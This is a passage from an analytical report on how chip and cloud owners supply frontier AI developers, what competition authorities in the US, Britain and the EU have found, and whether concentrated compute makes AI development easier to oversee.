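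Anthropic may still depend on Google's chips when it leases its own sites. According to Parekh, about $400 billion of Anthropic's commitments involve TPUs, which is about half of the total before the November amendment. Broadcom also backs some of the financing. One vehicle that bought TPUs and leases them to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Broadcom depends on Anthropic too, since Cape Fear Advisors estimates that the yearly value of their deals is at least 39 per cent of Broadcom's revenue.

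### OpenAI after Microsoft's exclusivity

Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025. It then kept a right of first refusal, meaning OpenAI had to offer it any new contract before going to another cloud. Microsoft gave up that right in OpenAI's restructuring of October 2025, when OpenAI committed to spend another $250 billion on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

OpenAI has since spread its orders widely. AIStockWire attributes about $300 billion of them to Oracle, all from Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. Amazon has $248 billion of contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic together, of which $110 billion is Anthropic's. The remaining $138 billion matches OpenAI's $38 billion contract from November 2025 plus a $100 billion extension in early 2026, which included a commitment to use Trainium. Microsoft's $250 billion is therefore about a third of OpenAI's total. OpenAI has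 published no filing like Anthropic's, and most of its contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms, so its commitments may be much less firm than Anthropic's.

OpenAI's history is a better example of exclusivity weakening over time than of a supplier holding a customer back. An early investor had the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing but gave it up as OpenAI grew. OpenAI probably needed more compute than any single cloud provider could build in time. A smaller developer with the same clause would have had less bargaining power.

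In October 2026 OpenAI also planned to buy chips from Google, its closest competitor among the chip owners. The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* cites one person familiar with the plan and gives no price or quantity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026) describes the purchase as one of several ways for OpenAI to add computing power quickly. The reports should be read with caution, because Parekh described OpenAI as a TPU customer in June 2025, but five months later Patel and colleagues wrote that it had not deployed any TPUs. Trade between the two companies is growing, however. A week before the chip report, OpenAI said that it would offer its strongest models through Google Cloud, according to ServerNews' *OpenAI собралась закупать ИИ-чипы Google, чтобы меньше зависеть от Nvidia* (2026).

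### Did the threat of TPUs save OpenAI 30 per cent?

The figure of 30 per cent that OpenAI reportedly saved on its Nvidia hardware comes from Patel and colleagues, and other outlets repeated it as a discount. For example, The Decoder's *The mere existence of Google TPUs reportedly saved OpenAI 30%* describes OpenAI negotiating a lower price by credibly threatening to switch.

Patel and colleagues think that Nvidia keeps its largest customers by investing in them, without changing its prices. They estimate that such an investment is worth, to OpenAI, 30 per cent of the cost of its GPUs. Their article gives no evidence of a price cut of that size.

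A chip seller's investment saves its customer money only if the seller pays more for the customer's shares than other investors would. Suppose a developer buys $35 billion of GPUs, and Nvidia buys $10 billion of the developer's shares. The developer has to find only $25 billion elsewhere, 29 per cent less than the price of the GPUs, but it has also given up the shares. If another investor would have paid the same $10 billion for them, the developer has saved nothing. If others would have paid only $8 billion, it has saved $2 billion, or about 6 per cent.

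By the same method, Google's $30 billion of funding would be a 25 per cent discount on Anthropic's minimum spending, and Amazon's $20 billion of new money would be an 18 per cent discount. But counting investment as a discount can be very misleading. Amazon had put about $13 billion into Anthropic by the time it valued its stake at $238.7 billion. If Anthropic had borrowed that $13 billion at ordinary interest rates, its other shareholders would have been far better off, though it may not have been offered such a loan in 2023, when its prospects were much less certain.

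It is also unclear how much Google's chips influenced Nvidia's investment. Nvidia might invest in OpenAI to help a fast-growing customer pay for more GPUs. The evidence would be stronger if Nvidia gave better terms to developers that can run on TPUs than to similar developers that cannot. It is plausible that Nvidia will pay to keep a large customer, but the estimate of the saving is little better than a guess.

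A buyer can only threaten to move spending that it hasn't already promised. The same analysts warn, according to The Decoder, that Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, could become cheaper to use than Google's eighth-generation TPU, even for Google. If so, Anthropic would still owe Google its minimum spending until 2033.

### Google sells more widely, and developers build their own

Meta also buys from Google and competes with it in both AI and advertising. Patel and colleagues named Meta as a large TPU customer in November 2025, and Parekh still listed it as one a year later, alongside Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta owns more compute than most developers use and designs its own chips, so it could turn down a bad offer more easily than a start-up could.

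SpaceXAI rents machines to Google as well as to Anthropic. Even Google, the largest owner of AI compute, was short enough to rent from a competitor. SpaceXAI is trying to build the best models itself, yet it rents much of its compute to a stronger developer. This suggests that the rent was worth more to it than the extra training. Presumably it did not expect to win the race with those machines.

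Google is giving up some control over who uses its chips. In October 2026, Oracle became the first major cloud provider other than Google to offer TPUs. A developer that worries about Google seeing its usage can now rent TPUs from Oracle, which does not sell a competing frontier model. Google still decides how many TPUs Oracle gets. Amazon has not gone as far, and Trainium is available only through its cloud until 2027.

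OpenAI and Anthropic are also designing their own chips. This gives them bargaining power even if the chips are ordinary, but they will still share some suppliers with their rivals. Broadcom helps design Google's TPU and OpenAI's Jalapeño, and it finances Anthropic's TPU rent. A developer that replaces Google's chip with its own may still have to wait for Broadcom's engineers and TSMC's packaging.

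### What was left for smaller developers

OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89 per cent of the $1.57 trillion in AIStockWire's tally of these deals. Microsoft and Meta follow with $70.9 billion and $65.2 billion, leaving about $32 billion, or 2 per cent, for everyone else. The tally exaggerates the imbalance, because small developers rent by the hour or the month and don't announce it. It also covers promises for years ahead. At the end of 2025, users other than the five largest American developers still had roughly half or more of the compute in operation.

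The shortage of 2026 probably hurt smaller developers most through the smaller clouds, where they might otherwise have rented chips. Anthropic has committed $11.6 billion over seven years to Akamai, a company better known for speeding up websites. The yearly amount equals 39 per cent of Akamai's revenue. Anthropic's contract with Nscale, one of the newer AI clouds, is worth about 23 times Nscale's revenue each year. Nscale can't have had that much capacity already, so the contract must be paying for new data centres. Similarly, TeraWulf will deliver 401 megawatts of leased capacity in Kentucky in 2027 and 2028. Contracts like these add to the world's supply, but too late for developers who needed chips in 2026. Many of SpaceXAI's machines, however, already existed, and each one that Anthropic rented was unavailable to anyone else.

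The limited evidence on price supports the same conclusion. In late 2025, Google's list price for its older Trillium chip was $1.10 an hour more than Anthropic's estimated rate for the faster Ironwood. Large buyers get discounts in most industries, so the gap doesn't prove unfair treatment. But a newcomer paying list price would be at a much larger disadvantage than Anthropic.

Timing matters as much as size. Anthropic paid a substantial premium for the short-term contracts it signed in 2026, even though it is one of the industry's most sought-after customers. A start-up that can't commit billions over seven years always has to buy on short terms, so it presumably pays that premium or waits. Late deliveries lengthen the wait. Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned. Anthropic's contract lets it cancel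 any capacity Microsoft fails to deliver, but a small customer may not have won such a clause.

A small company without compiler engineers would also have got less out of each TPU it rented. The smallest company on Patel and colleagues' list of expected TPU buyers was SSI (Safe Superintelligence), a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. SSI had few employees but had raised billions of dollars, so it is not a typical small developer.

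None of this shows that Google or Amazon tried to hold back small developers. A cloud company short of chips would favour customers who sign ten-year contracts whether or not it had its own models. Oracle, which has no frontier model to protect, sold about $300 billion of capacity to a single buyer. The cloud companies hold the price and waiting-time records that could distinguish an ordinary preference for big customers from favouritism.

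## What have competition authorities found?

No competition authority in the United States, Britain or the European Union has publicly found that a custom accelerator harmed competition. Their cases have been about cloud contracts, shareholdings in AI developers and Google's search engine, and the chips have been only a minor part of them. The most important and most recent decision came on 8 December 2026, when the European Commission, the EU's executive, placed Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, but not Google's, under its strictest rules for digital companies.

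### Shareholdings in AI developers

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered five companies to hand over information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC found that the partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment and that each cloud company also develops its own AI models. The agency used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, so its January 2025 staff report described the contracts but had no power to change them.

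FTC staff found that the developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud. The investors also received a share of revenue or profits, and some had a right to be consulted on the developer's decisions or a degree of exclusivity. The report also discusses sensitive technical and business information that the cloud partners could see and others perhaps could not. That information could be valuable to a chip designer. When Amazon first invested in Anthropic in 2023, the companies announced that Anthropic would help develop future Trainium chips. Amazon's engineers therefore learn what a frontier model needs from the people who train one, while an independent chip company has to find such a customer itself.

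According to the FTC, Lina Khan, then its chair, said on publication that such partnerships can create lock-in and deprive start-ups of key AI inputs. Two of the five commissioners accepted only part of the report. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Melissa Holyoak joined, called AI a possible driving force for innovation and growth. Three days later Ferguson became chair. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke judged in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) that the report's significance under the Trump administration was uncertain. In July 2025 the White House told the FTC to check that investigations begun under President Biden did not unduly burden AI innovation.

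A separate FTC inquiry into Microsoft began in late 2024 and continued after the change of government. It covers cloud computing, software licences and AI. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that the agency was asking Microsoft's competitors whether the company makes its software harder or more expensive to use on other clouds. The FTC had not filed a complaint by then. The inquiry is mainly about Windows and Office, and Microsoft's Maia chip has no obvious part in it.

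Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked at five of the partnerships to see whether any amounted to a merger, and stopped none. British law sets a lower bar than most. The CMA can review a deal if one company gains "material influence" over another's policy and the business is large enough in Britain. Material influence can come with well under half the votes.

| Deal | Decision | Reason |
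|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection (staff hired, models licensed) | September 2024 | A merger, but unlikely to reduce competition substantially |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's British business was too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but no later move to control |

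The CMA would probably reach a different conclusion about Anthropic's size if it reviewed the Amazon deal today. Anthropic's UK turnover was under £70 million at the time of the review, but its worldwide revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Amazon's lack of voting rights in Anthropic would still count against a finding that it influences the company.

In the OpenAI case, the CMA gave some weight to OpenAI becoming less reliant on Microsoft for compute during the review, so it treated the supply of compute as a possible source of influence over a developer. But merger law is about who controls a company, and a developer can depend heavily on a supplier that has no control over it. Google's 14.99 per cent stake in Anthropic carries no votes and gives it little influence over Anthropic's decisions. Anthropic's promise to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google ties the companies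 together much more strongly, but an ordinary supply contract does not count as a merger.

### The forced sale that the Justice Department dropped

The one attempt to make a chip owner sell its stake in a developer came in a case about web search. The US Justice Department sued Google in 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, largely by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default. As a remedy, the department asked the judge in November 2024 to make Google sell its Chrome browser and to bar it from holding stakes in companies whose AI products might compete with search, which would have forced it to sell its shares in Anthropic.

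The department reasoned that people had begun asking chatbots questions they used to type into Google, and that a monopolist should not own part of its likely challengers. Anthropic objected, telling the court that a forced sale would lower its value and make it harder to raise money. In March 2025 the department withdrew the request, citing a risk of unintended consequences in a fast-changing industry. It asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments, and still wanted Google to sell Chrome.

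Mehta refused that in September 2025. He thought chatbots had changed the case because their makers were better placed to compete with Google than almost any search company had been for decades. His order bans exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, browser and Gemini app, and makes Google share some search data with competitors. In December he limited default-placement contracts to a year. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department did the same in February. The appeals are unlikely to revive the proposal to force a sale of AI stakes, because the department dropped that demand before he ruled.

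Google's chips were never an issue in the case. Even the original proposal would have let Google keep all its TPUs and all its contracts to supply Anthropic. The proposal might have made Anthropic's position worse, because Google would have had more reason to cut off a rival it no longer partly owned.

### Britain's cloud inquiry

From October 2023 to July 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated whether competition in cloud services worked well for British customers. It found that AWS and Microsoft each received 30 to 40 per cent of British customers' spending on rented computing infrastructure, with Google a distant third, and that fewer than 1 per cent of customers changed provider in a year. TVBEurope's *UK Competition and Markets Authority calls for increased competition in cloud market* lists the barriers the CMA identified, including fees for moving data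 out (egress fees), technical differences between clouds and a shortage of staff who know more than one cloud. Economies of scale also kept small providers from competing.

The CMA also objected to Microsoft's software licences. It found that the terms for running Microsoft's products on other clouds made AWS and Google less competitive.

In the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*, an independent inquiry group recommended that the authority consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status". This status, created by a 2024 law, lets the CMA write rules of conduct for a particular company. The CMA's board instead accepted voluntary commitments from both companies on 31 March 2026, covering egress fees and links between clouds. It also announced an investigation of Microsoft's business software. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*,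 a law firm's note, reports that the board relied on changes the companies had made since the inquiry ended. The commitments are non-binding, as Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation* points out.

Microsoft's *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026) presented its changes as a way to let British customers run their work in the cloud of their choice. In *Actions on cloud and business software*, the CMA's board promised to ask customers and competitors whether the changes had helped and to review progress after six months.

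That review came on 16 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* that both companies had dropped fees for customers who move their data to another provider and connected their data centres directly to competitors', starting with Google's. The CMA now wants customers to be able to manage logins across several clouds and to move whole systems more easily. It plans another update in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a full cloud investigation. AWS welcomed the update and pointed to its investment in tools that work across clouds.

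On the same day, the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, including Windows, Office and databases, with a final decision due by February 2027. Microsoft rejected the proposal and said all its products, including its Copilot assistant, are open. The CMA wants to look first at how Microsoft licenses software to rival clouds and whether customers can freely choose other AI tools. This could matter to developers that sell AI assistants to offices, but it would not help developers looking for chips.

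The British remedies suit ordinary businesses better than AI developers. Egress fees are trivial next to a frontier developer's compute bill, which runs to billions. A direct link between two clouds lets a company keep data in one and run software in the other, but it does not make code written for Trainium run on a TPU.

### Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) puts special duties on "gatekeepers", companies that stand between many businesses and their customers. A service normally qualifies if it has at least 45 million monthly end users in the EU and 10,000 business users a year, and its owner has a large turnover or stock-market value. AWS and Azure miss these thresholds. For example, people who watch a film streamed from Amazon's servers are customers of the streaming company, and few have ever dealt with AWS.

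The Commission can also designate a service after an investigation, if it finds that the company has a significant impact on the EU market, that the service is an important gateway, and that its position is entrenched and durable. It opened such investigations into AWS and Azure on 18 November 2025 (European Commission, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). In a third investigation, it is examining whether the DMA's duties fit cloud services.

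The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) set out the case in June. Amazon and Microsoft were already gatekeepers for other services, which showed their impact. Their clouds had held the largest and second largest positions in the EU for years, and the companies seemed to have invested far more than competitors. Customers faced high costs to leave. The Commission also found that the two companies' AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement", and that the companies seemed to keep much of the new demand that AI creates.

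This finding is the most relevant to the dispute over entrenchment, and the Commission itself used the word "entrenched". But the evidence is about businesses that buy cloud services. A bank whose software uses Amazon's databases will tend to use the AI models that Amazon offers alongside them. That protects Amazon's cloud revenue and may help whichever developers it hosts, including Anthropic. The Commission did not say that Amazon or Microsoft had withheld chips from a rival developer.

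The final decision followed on 8 December. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said it would make cloud companies "compete on merit", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU tightens competition rules for Amazon, Microsoft cloud services*. AWS called the decision "wrong on the facts and the law" and said it would appeal. Microsoft accused the Commission of ignoring Google's growing power. The two companies have six months to comply, until June 2027 according to El Folio's *La UE pone bajo vigilancia la nube de Amazon y Microsoft* (2026).

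In *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services*, the Open Markets Institute had welcomed the June finding and accused Amazon and Microsoft of locking customers in and competitors out. Others doubt that the DMA suits cloud services. The International Center for Law and Economics, an American research group, warned that "gatekeeper" might come to mean only "big" if the Commission could set its own thresholds aside (ICLE, 2026). In *Gatekeepers in the Cloud*, Manganelli (2026) accepts that there is a problem but blames the design of the DMA. Manganelli argues that it was designed for two-sided platforms, such as an app store with developers on one side and phone owners on the other. A cloud is one stage in a supply chain, so tests that count users on both sides measure little. Manganelli proposes a duty of "cloud neutrality" instead.

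The criticism matters for chips because several of the DMA's strongest duties don't extend to clouds. Foo's *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech “gatekeeper” rules* lists limits on self-preferencing among the obligations, but the law defines self-preferencing narrowly, as favouring one's own products in rankings. Amazon may not push its own models to the top of a list of AI services, but it may still give its own researchers the first Trainium4 machines. The duty to offer access on fair and non-discriminatory terms covers only app stores, search engines and social networks.

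One duty does help a developer that rents from a competitor, because it bars a gatekeeper from using business customers' non-public data to compete with them. Anthropic told its investors that its suppliers might use what they learn from its computing usage in their own strategies. In the EU, Amazon and Microsoft would risk a fine of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover for doing so. The duty applies to services offered to customers in the EU, so it is doubtful whether it covers a training run in Indiana.

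### Why Google's cloud falls outside

Google has the largest fleet of custom accelerators and more AI compute than any other company. But the CMA's inquiry group recommended action only on the two largest cloud providers, AWS and Azure, and the Commission opened investigations of the same two. Google was left out because both authorities looked at cloud services as a whole, where it ranks third. El Folio gives world market shares for early 2026 of 28 per cent for AWS, 21 per cent for Azure and 14 per cent for Google Cloud. The Commission's argument that AWS and Azure have led for many years could not apply to Google, which has never been first or second.

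Those shares include revenue from web hosting, databases and storage, as well as AI. The companies rank differently by chip count. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and it has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud. That half is roughly 2.5 million H100e, more than any developer used. Some of it runs Gemini for business customers, so the amount available to rent is smaller. Still, if the Commission had asked who supplies compute to frontier developers, it would have had difficulty leaving Google out.

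Microsoft, which has an obvious interest, complains that a decision without Google risks distorting competition. Leaving Google out is defensible for ordinary cloud customers, who gain from a strong third provider that the rules do not burden. It is harder to defend for AI developers, because Google is already one of their main suppliers.

Google's exemption may not last. Google Cloud's sales more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If they doubled again while Azure's grew by 40 per cent, Google Cloud would grow from two-thirds of Azure's size to about 95 per cent. The Commission can open a new investigation at any time, and because Google is already a gatekeeper for search and other services, it would only have to consider the cloud business. Google also has to follow the EU's Data Act, a separate law that covers cloud providers in general and is due to ban charges for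 switching provider from January 2027.

### Cases about chips

Competition authorities that have examined AI chips directly have focused on Nvidia's rather than custom ones. French officials searched the company's offices in 2023, and in a 2024 study the French authority expressed concern about developers' dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software and about its investments in AI clouds such as CoreWeave. The US Justice Department took the lead in investigating Nvidia the same year, and press reports said it was asking whether Nvidia penalises buyers who also use other chips. Nvidia replied that it wins on merit and that customers can choose what suits them. In December 2024 the European Commission cleared Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a software company, but found that Nvidia was probably dominant in data-centre GPUs. China's market regulator went further, saying in September 2025 that Nvidia had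 broken the country's competition law in a case stemming from its purchase of the networking company Mellanox.

If Nvidia does punish clouds that host competing hardware, as Patel and colleagues suspect, Google and Amazon are among the victims. An order against Nvidia in these inquiries would help the owners of custom chips sell more of them.

The clearest example of an authority acting on the fear of foreclosure in chips is the FTC's lawsuit over Nvidia's proposed purchase of Arm, a British company whose processor designs many chip makers license. Nvidia agreed to buy Arm for $40 billion in 2020, and the FTC sued in December 2021. The agency argued that Nvidia could use Arm to weaken rivals that depended on Arm's designs, including makers of processors for cloud data centres, and that Nvidia would see the confidential plans those rivals share with Arm. Nvidia abandoned the deal in February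 2022. The FTC did not have to show that anyone had already suffered harm, because merger law is concerned with a deal's likely effects.

Merger authorities never review a chip that a company develops itself. Google built the TPU with its own staff and contractors. Amazon did buy Annapurna Labs, but in 2015, long before anyone saw it as a route to frontier AI. An authority worried about TPUs would have to show that Google abused a dominant position. But TPUs made up only about a fifth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, far behind Nvidia's chips, and European authorities rarely find dominance below a share of about 40 per cent.

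Under American law, another obstacle is that even a monopolist has had little duty to deal with its rivals since the Supreme Court's *Trinko* decision in 2004. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the Court held the owner of three ski mountains liable for ending a profitable joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. By this logic, Google took no legal risk while it kept its TPUs to itself. Now that it has sold them to Anthropic at a profit, it would take slightly more risk if it stopped without a business reason.

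### Which remedies would reach a custom chip?

Authorities have ordered, accepted or asked for several kinds of remedy, and most would leave an owner free to do what it likes with its chips.

| Remedy | Where it comes from | Effect on a custom chip |
|---|---|---|
| Easier switching | British commitments; EU law | Small, because rewriting code costs far more than moving data |
| Interoperability between clouds | British commitments; EU law | Small, unless it extends to the software that runs on the chips |
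| Ban on using customers' data against them | Digital Markets Act | Indirect; protects a tenant's plans but not its place in the queue |
| Advance notice of investments | US Justice Department, March 2025 | None on chips or supply contracts |
| Forced sale of stakes | US Justice Department, dropped in March 2025 | None; may weaken the owner's reason to keep supplying |
| Separation of cloud from models | No authority in these cases | Direct, if the chips go with the cloud |

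The EU already requires gatekeepers to tell the Commission about planned acquisitions in the digital sector, even small ones. The rule covers only deals that bring control, so Google could buy more non-voting shares in Anthropic without having to give notice under it.

Interoperability requirements could do more if regulators applied them to chips. Google might have to publish the compilers and libraries that its own engineers use for TPUs, which Patel and colleagues say it has withheld. Small developers would then get more computation from each chip they rent. But the order would also make TPUs more attractive than Trainium, which might raise Google's market share.

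Structural separation would stop one company from owning both the cloud and the models. A 1906 American statute applied the same idea to railways, barring them from carrying most goods they had produced themselves so that they could not deny wagons to competing coal mines. Khan, before joining the FTC, argued in a 2019 law review article for similar rules for dominant digital platforms. If Google had to split its cloud from Gemini, the new cloud company would have no model of its own to favour. The company building Gemini would presumably pay close to what cloud customers pay for an Ironwood chip, which is about a quarter more than the chip costs Google.

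The split would also reduce what Google's chip designers learn from the people who build Gemini, whom they consult about what the next TPU should do. It would be hard to decide which company should get the chips. If the TPU went with Gemini, the model company would still own an input that its rivals rent. Anthropic, which depends on TPUs and on Google's money, might suffer while the companies sorted this out. The evidence for a measure this drastic is thin, since Google and Amazon have both sold their chips to rival developers in very large quantities.

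A duty to treat outside customers and in-house teams alike could cover access to custom chips without a break-up. Google, for example, would have to offer each new generation of TPU to outside customers when it gave it to Gemini's developers, and on comparable terms. The Commission could move in this direction if its third investigation concludes that the DMA's duties need updating for clouds, and the CMA could write a similar rule for any cloud company it gives strategic market status. A cruder rule would reserve a fixed share of capacity for outside customers, as the Commission did with trains in the Channel Tunnel. That would change little at Google, where about half the machine-learning compute already goes to the cloud business.

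Even a rule requiring equal treatment would be hard to enforce. A cloud owner can say that its own teams use a new system first to find faults, and sometimes that will be true. To check, the authority would need the cloud's records of who asked for machines, when they got them and at what price. The DMA lets the Commission demand such records from Amazon and Microsoft. After the two companies have to comply in June 2027, outsiders may learn more about how a cloud divides its chips between its own teams and its customers.

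## Are a few chip and cloud owners easier to oversee?

A competition authority wants a cloud company's records to learn who got chips and on what terms, and an authority worried about dangerous AI would want the same records to learn who is training a very large model. Some researchers think this kind of supervision could work because so few companies own the chips. They call it compute governance, which means using control over computing power, or knowledge of it, to steer and check AI development.

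Those who think concentration makes oversight easier argue that training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of compute, which governments can find, count and deny to people. Governments can't easily do that with data or ideas. Few companies make the chips and few run them in large numbers, so a government could supervise the frontier by supervising those companies. Custom chips strengthen some parts of this argument and weaken others.

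### Where the idea comes from

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) gave the argument its standard form. Large training runs take thousands of chips in buildings the size of football fields, and the paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the world drew more than 100 megawatts in 2023. A chip can do only one user's work at a time, so whoever holds it can shut others out, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Chips also have known speeds, and their supply depends on a few companies such as TSMC and ASML.

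Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could use these properties to see who is developing what, to direct compute towards useful work, and to enforce rules. Their examples include an international register of chips and physical limits on the links between them. The authors disagree about which of these would be desirable, but agree that rules about the use of finished models would not be enough, because a copy of a model runs on fairly little hardware and a thief could run a stolen one anywhere.

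*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies that rent out compute help oversee AI developers. Banks already have to check their customers' identities and report suspicious payments, and airlines have to check passengers and sometimes refuse to carry them. A cloud company could likewise protect its customers' models from theft, keep records of large computing jobs, verify what developers tell the government, and cut off a developer that breaks the rules.

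Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, applied the idea to international agreements modelled on nuclear ones. He counted 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the nuclear goods that governments control, compared with one to three for many steps in the AI supply chain. In 2026 Epoch AI estimated who owns the chips, and Akimitsu measured concentration at each layer, which strengthened the evidence for the claim about supply. By then three American states were using training compute to decide which developers to regulate.

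### How big is a run worth watching?

The usual cut-off is 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used it in 2023, and the three state laws use it now. Heim and colleagues estimated that reaching it would take about 60,000 Nvidia H100s running for 90 days at 34 per cent of their peak speed. That looks too high, because on the same assumptions it would take about 19,000 chips at the H100's peak 8-bit speed, or about 38,000 at its 16-bit speed, which is half as fast.

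A single pod of 9,216 Google Ironwood chips, running at 30 per cent of its peak 8-bit speed, does almost exactly 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. The table extends the calculation to larger runs, using Epoch AI's figure of roughly 1,700 watts for each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment.

| Training run (operations) | H100e for 90 days | Ironwood pods | Electrical load | Share of Google's TPUs, end of 2025 |
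|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | about 21,000 | 1 | 16 megawatts | 0.5% |
| 10²⁷ | about 210,000 | 10 | 160 megawatts | 5% |
| 10²⁸ | about 2.1 million | 100 | 1,600 megawatts | 53% |

Google could not hide a run of 10²⁸ operations from its electricity suppliers or its own staff. A run at the legal threshold is easier to hide because it draws only 16 megawatts and can share a building with machines that rank search results. Outsiders already track many of the largest AI sites, but Sastry and colleagues point out that finding a data centre doesn't show which models it hosts. Outsiders need the owner to report that.

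The threshold also becomes easier to reach as chips multiply. The world's roughly 44 million H100e in mid-2026 could have done about 2,000 threshold-sized runs at once if they had done nothing else. Better algorithms let smaller runs produce models that once needed larger ones, as Goldstein and Salib argued about catching up with the leaders. A government can raise the threshold to keep the number of supervised companies small, as Belfield expects, but it then stops monitoring runs below it that might by then produce a dangerous model. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less useful if developers no longer needed giant training runs.

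### What a cloud provider can see

A company that rents out chips learns a lot about a customer's job without reading the code. Its billing records show which machines the customer used and for how long. Multiplying that time by the machines' combined peak speed gives an upper limit on the computation the job used. The network layout shows which machines could have worked together, and power use and traffic between chips help distinguish training from serving users. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably use this information to spot a large training run and estimate its size.

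None of it shows what data the model was trained on or whether the developer ran a safety test, and customers would not let a provider read their code to find out. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will help. It uses a sealed area on some chips that can issue a proof about a job without revealing the job's contents. As of 2024, nobody had shown that this worked for such checks in commercial service.

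A developer could try to stay under the threshold by splitting a training run between providers. To catch this, a provider could flag any customer with enough chips at one time to reach the threshold within a normal training period, and providers could share information with each other. They might have to share it even when customers are honest. Anthropic, for example, rents from several suppliers, so none of them sees all of its work.

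All of this depends on the provider and the developer being separate companies. Heim and colleagues say that a company's use of its own machines should count like any other use, and that a provider and developer that are the same firm or close partners have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting".

At the frontier, cloud owners would mostly be overseeing their own corporate groups or customers in which they hold shares. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI accounted for 52 per cent of the compute that the five leading American developers used in December 2025, and they relied mainly on machines that their own corporate groups owned. OpenAI and Anthropic used the other 48 per cent, and much of it came from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which hold shares in the developers they supply. A shareholder is a poor overseer because it has a reason to overlook a customer's breach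 of the rules, since enforcement would lose it rent and lower the value of its stake. Google also competes with Anthropic, which makes it a poor overseer for the opposite reason, because it may report Anthropic too eagerly.

### Google, Anthropic and a buyer of Nvidia chips

Suppose three developers each train a model with 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. Google uses its own TPUs, Anthropic rents TPUs from Google Cloud, and the third has bought Nvidia GPUs and runs them in its own building.

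| | Google, own TPUs | Anthropic, rented TPUs | Developer with its own Nvidia GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who else knows how many chips it has? | Broadcom and TSMC, roughly | Google Cloud | Nvidia or the server maker, at the time of sale |
| Who else could recognise the run? | Nobody, without Google's records | Google Cloud | Nobody, without the developer's records |
| Who else could stop it at once? | Nobody, without a legal order | Google Cloud | Nobody, without a legal order |
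| Who could refuse it more chips later? | Broadcom, TSMC, Nvidia | Google and its other suppliers | Nvidia |

There is a sales record for Google's chips one step further up the supply chain, in Broadcom's accounts, but it doesn't show how Google divides the chips between its own teams and its cloud customers.

Nvidia's records are less reliable than they may seem, because the company sells much of its hardware through server makers. Its annual report, which Epoch AI quotes, calls the revenue it attributes to indirect customers "an estimation". In 2026 the US Justice Department accused several employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of illegally shipping at least $500 million worth of Nvidia servers to China. Epoch AI also mentions an allegation that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered. TPUs were probably easier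 to track while Google kept them all, since chips are hard to smuggle if they stay with one company. Google loses some of that advantage as it sells TPUs more widely.

An outside provider therefore can't see what a developer does on machines it owns, whoever designed the chips. SpaceXAI, which uses Nvidia GPUs, is in some ways easier to observe than Google. Epoch AI can estimate SpaceXAI's compute much more precisely than Google DeepMind's because SpaceXAI concentrates its chips in a few known sites. Google's size and its many other uses for TPUs obscure its training runs more than the chip's design does.

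Anthropic is also moving out of the middle column, as more of its compute goes to sites that partners such as Fluidstack run for it. Such a host sees the electricity use and perhaps the network traffic, but may know much less about Anthropic's work than Google Cloud does. Competition authorities would probably welcome Anthropic's growing independence from a rival, but a safety regulator that relied on cloud companies would lose its best source of information.

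### Checks inside the chip

A check built into the chip could work without anyone from outside the company entering the building. Sastry and colleagues discuss limits on how many chips can be linked together, chips that an authority can disable remotely, and chips that start a very large run only when several parties agree. Belfield would begin with a unique number for every advanced chip and a register of owners, then add random inspections. He also describes a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A late response may mean the chip is busy with an undeclared run, and the inspector learns nothing else about its work.

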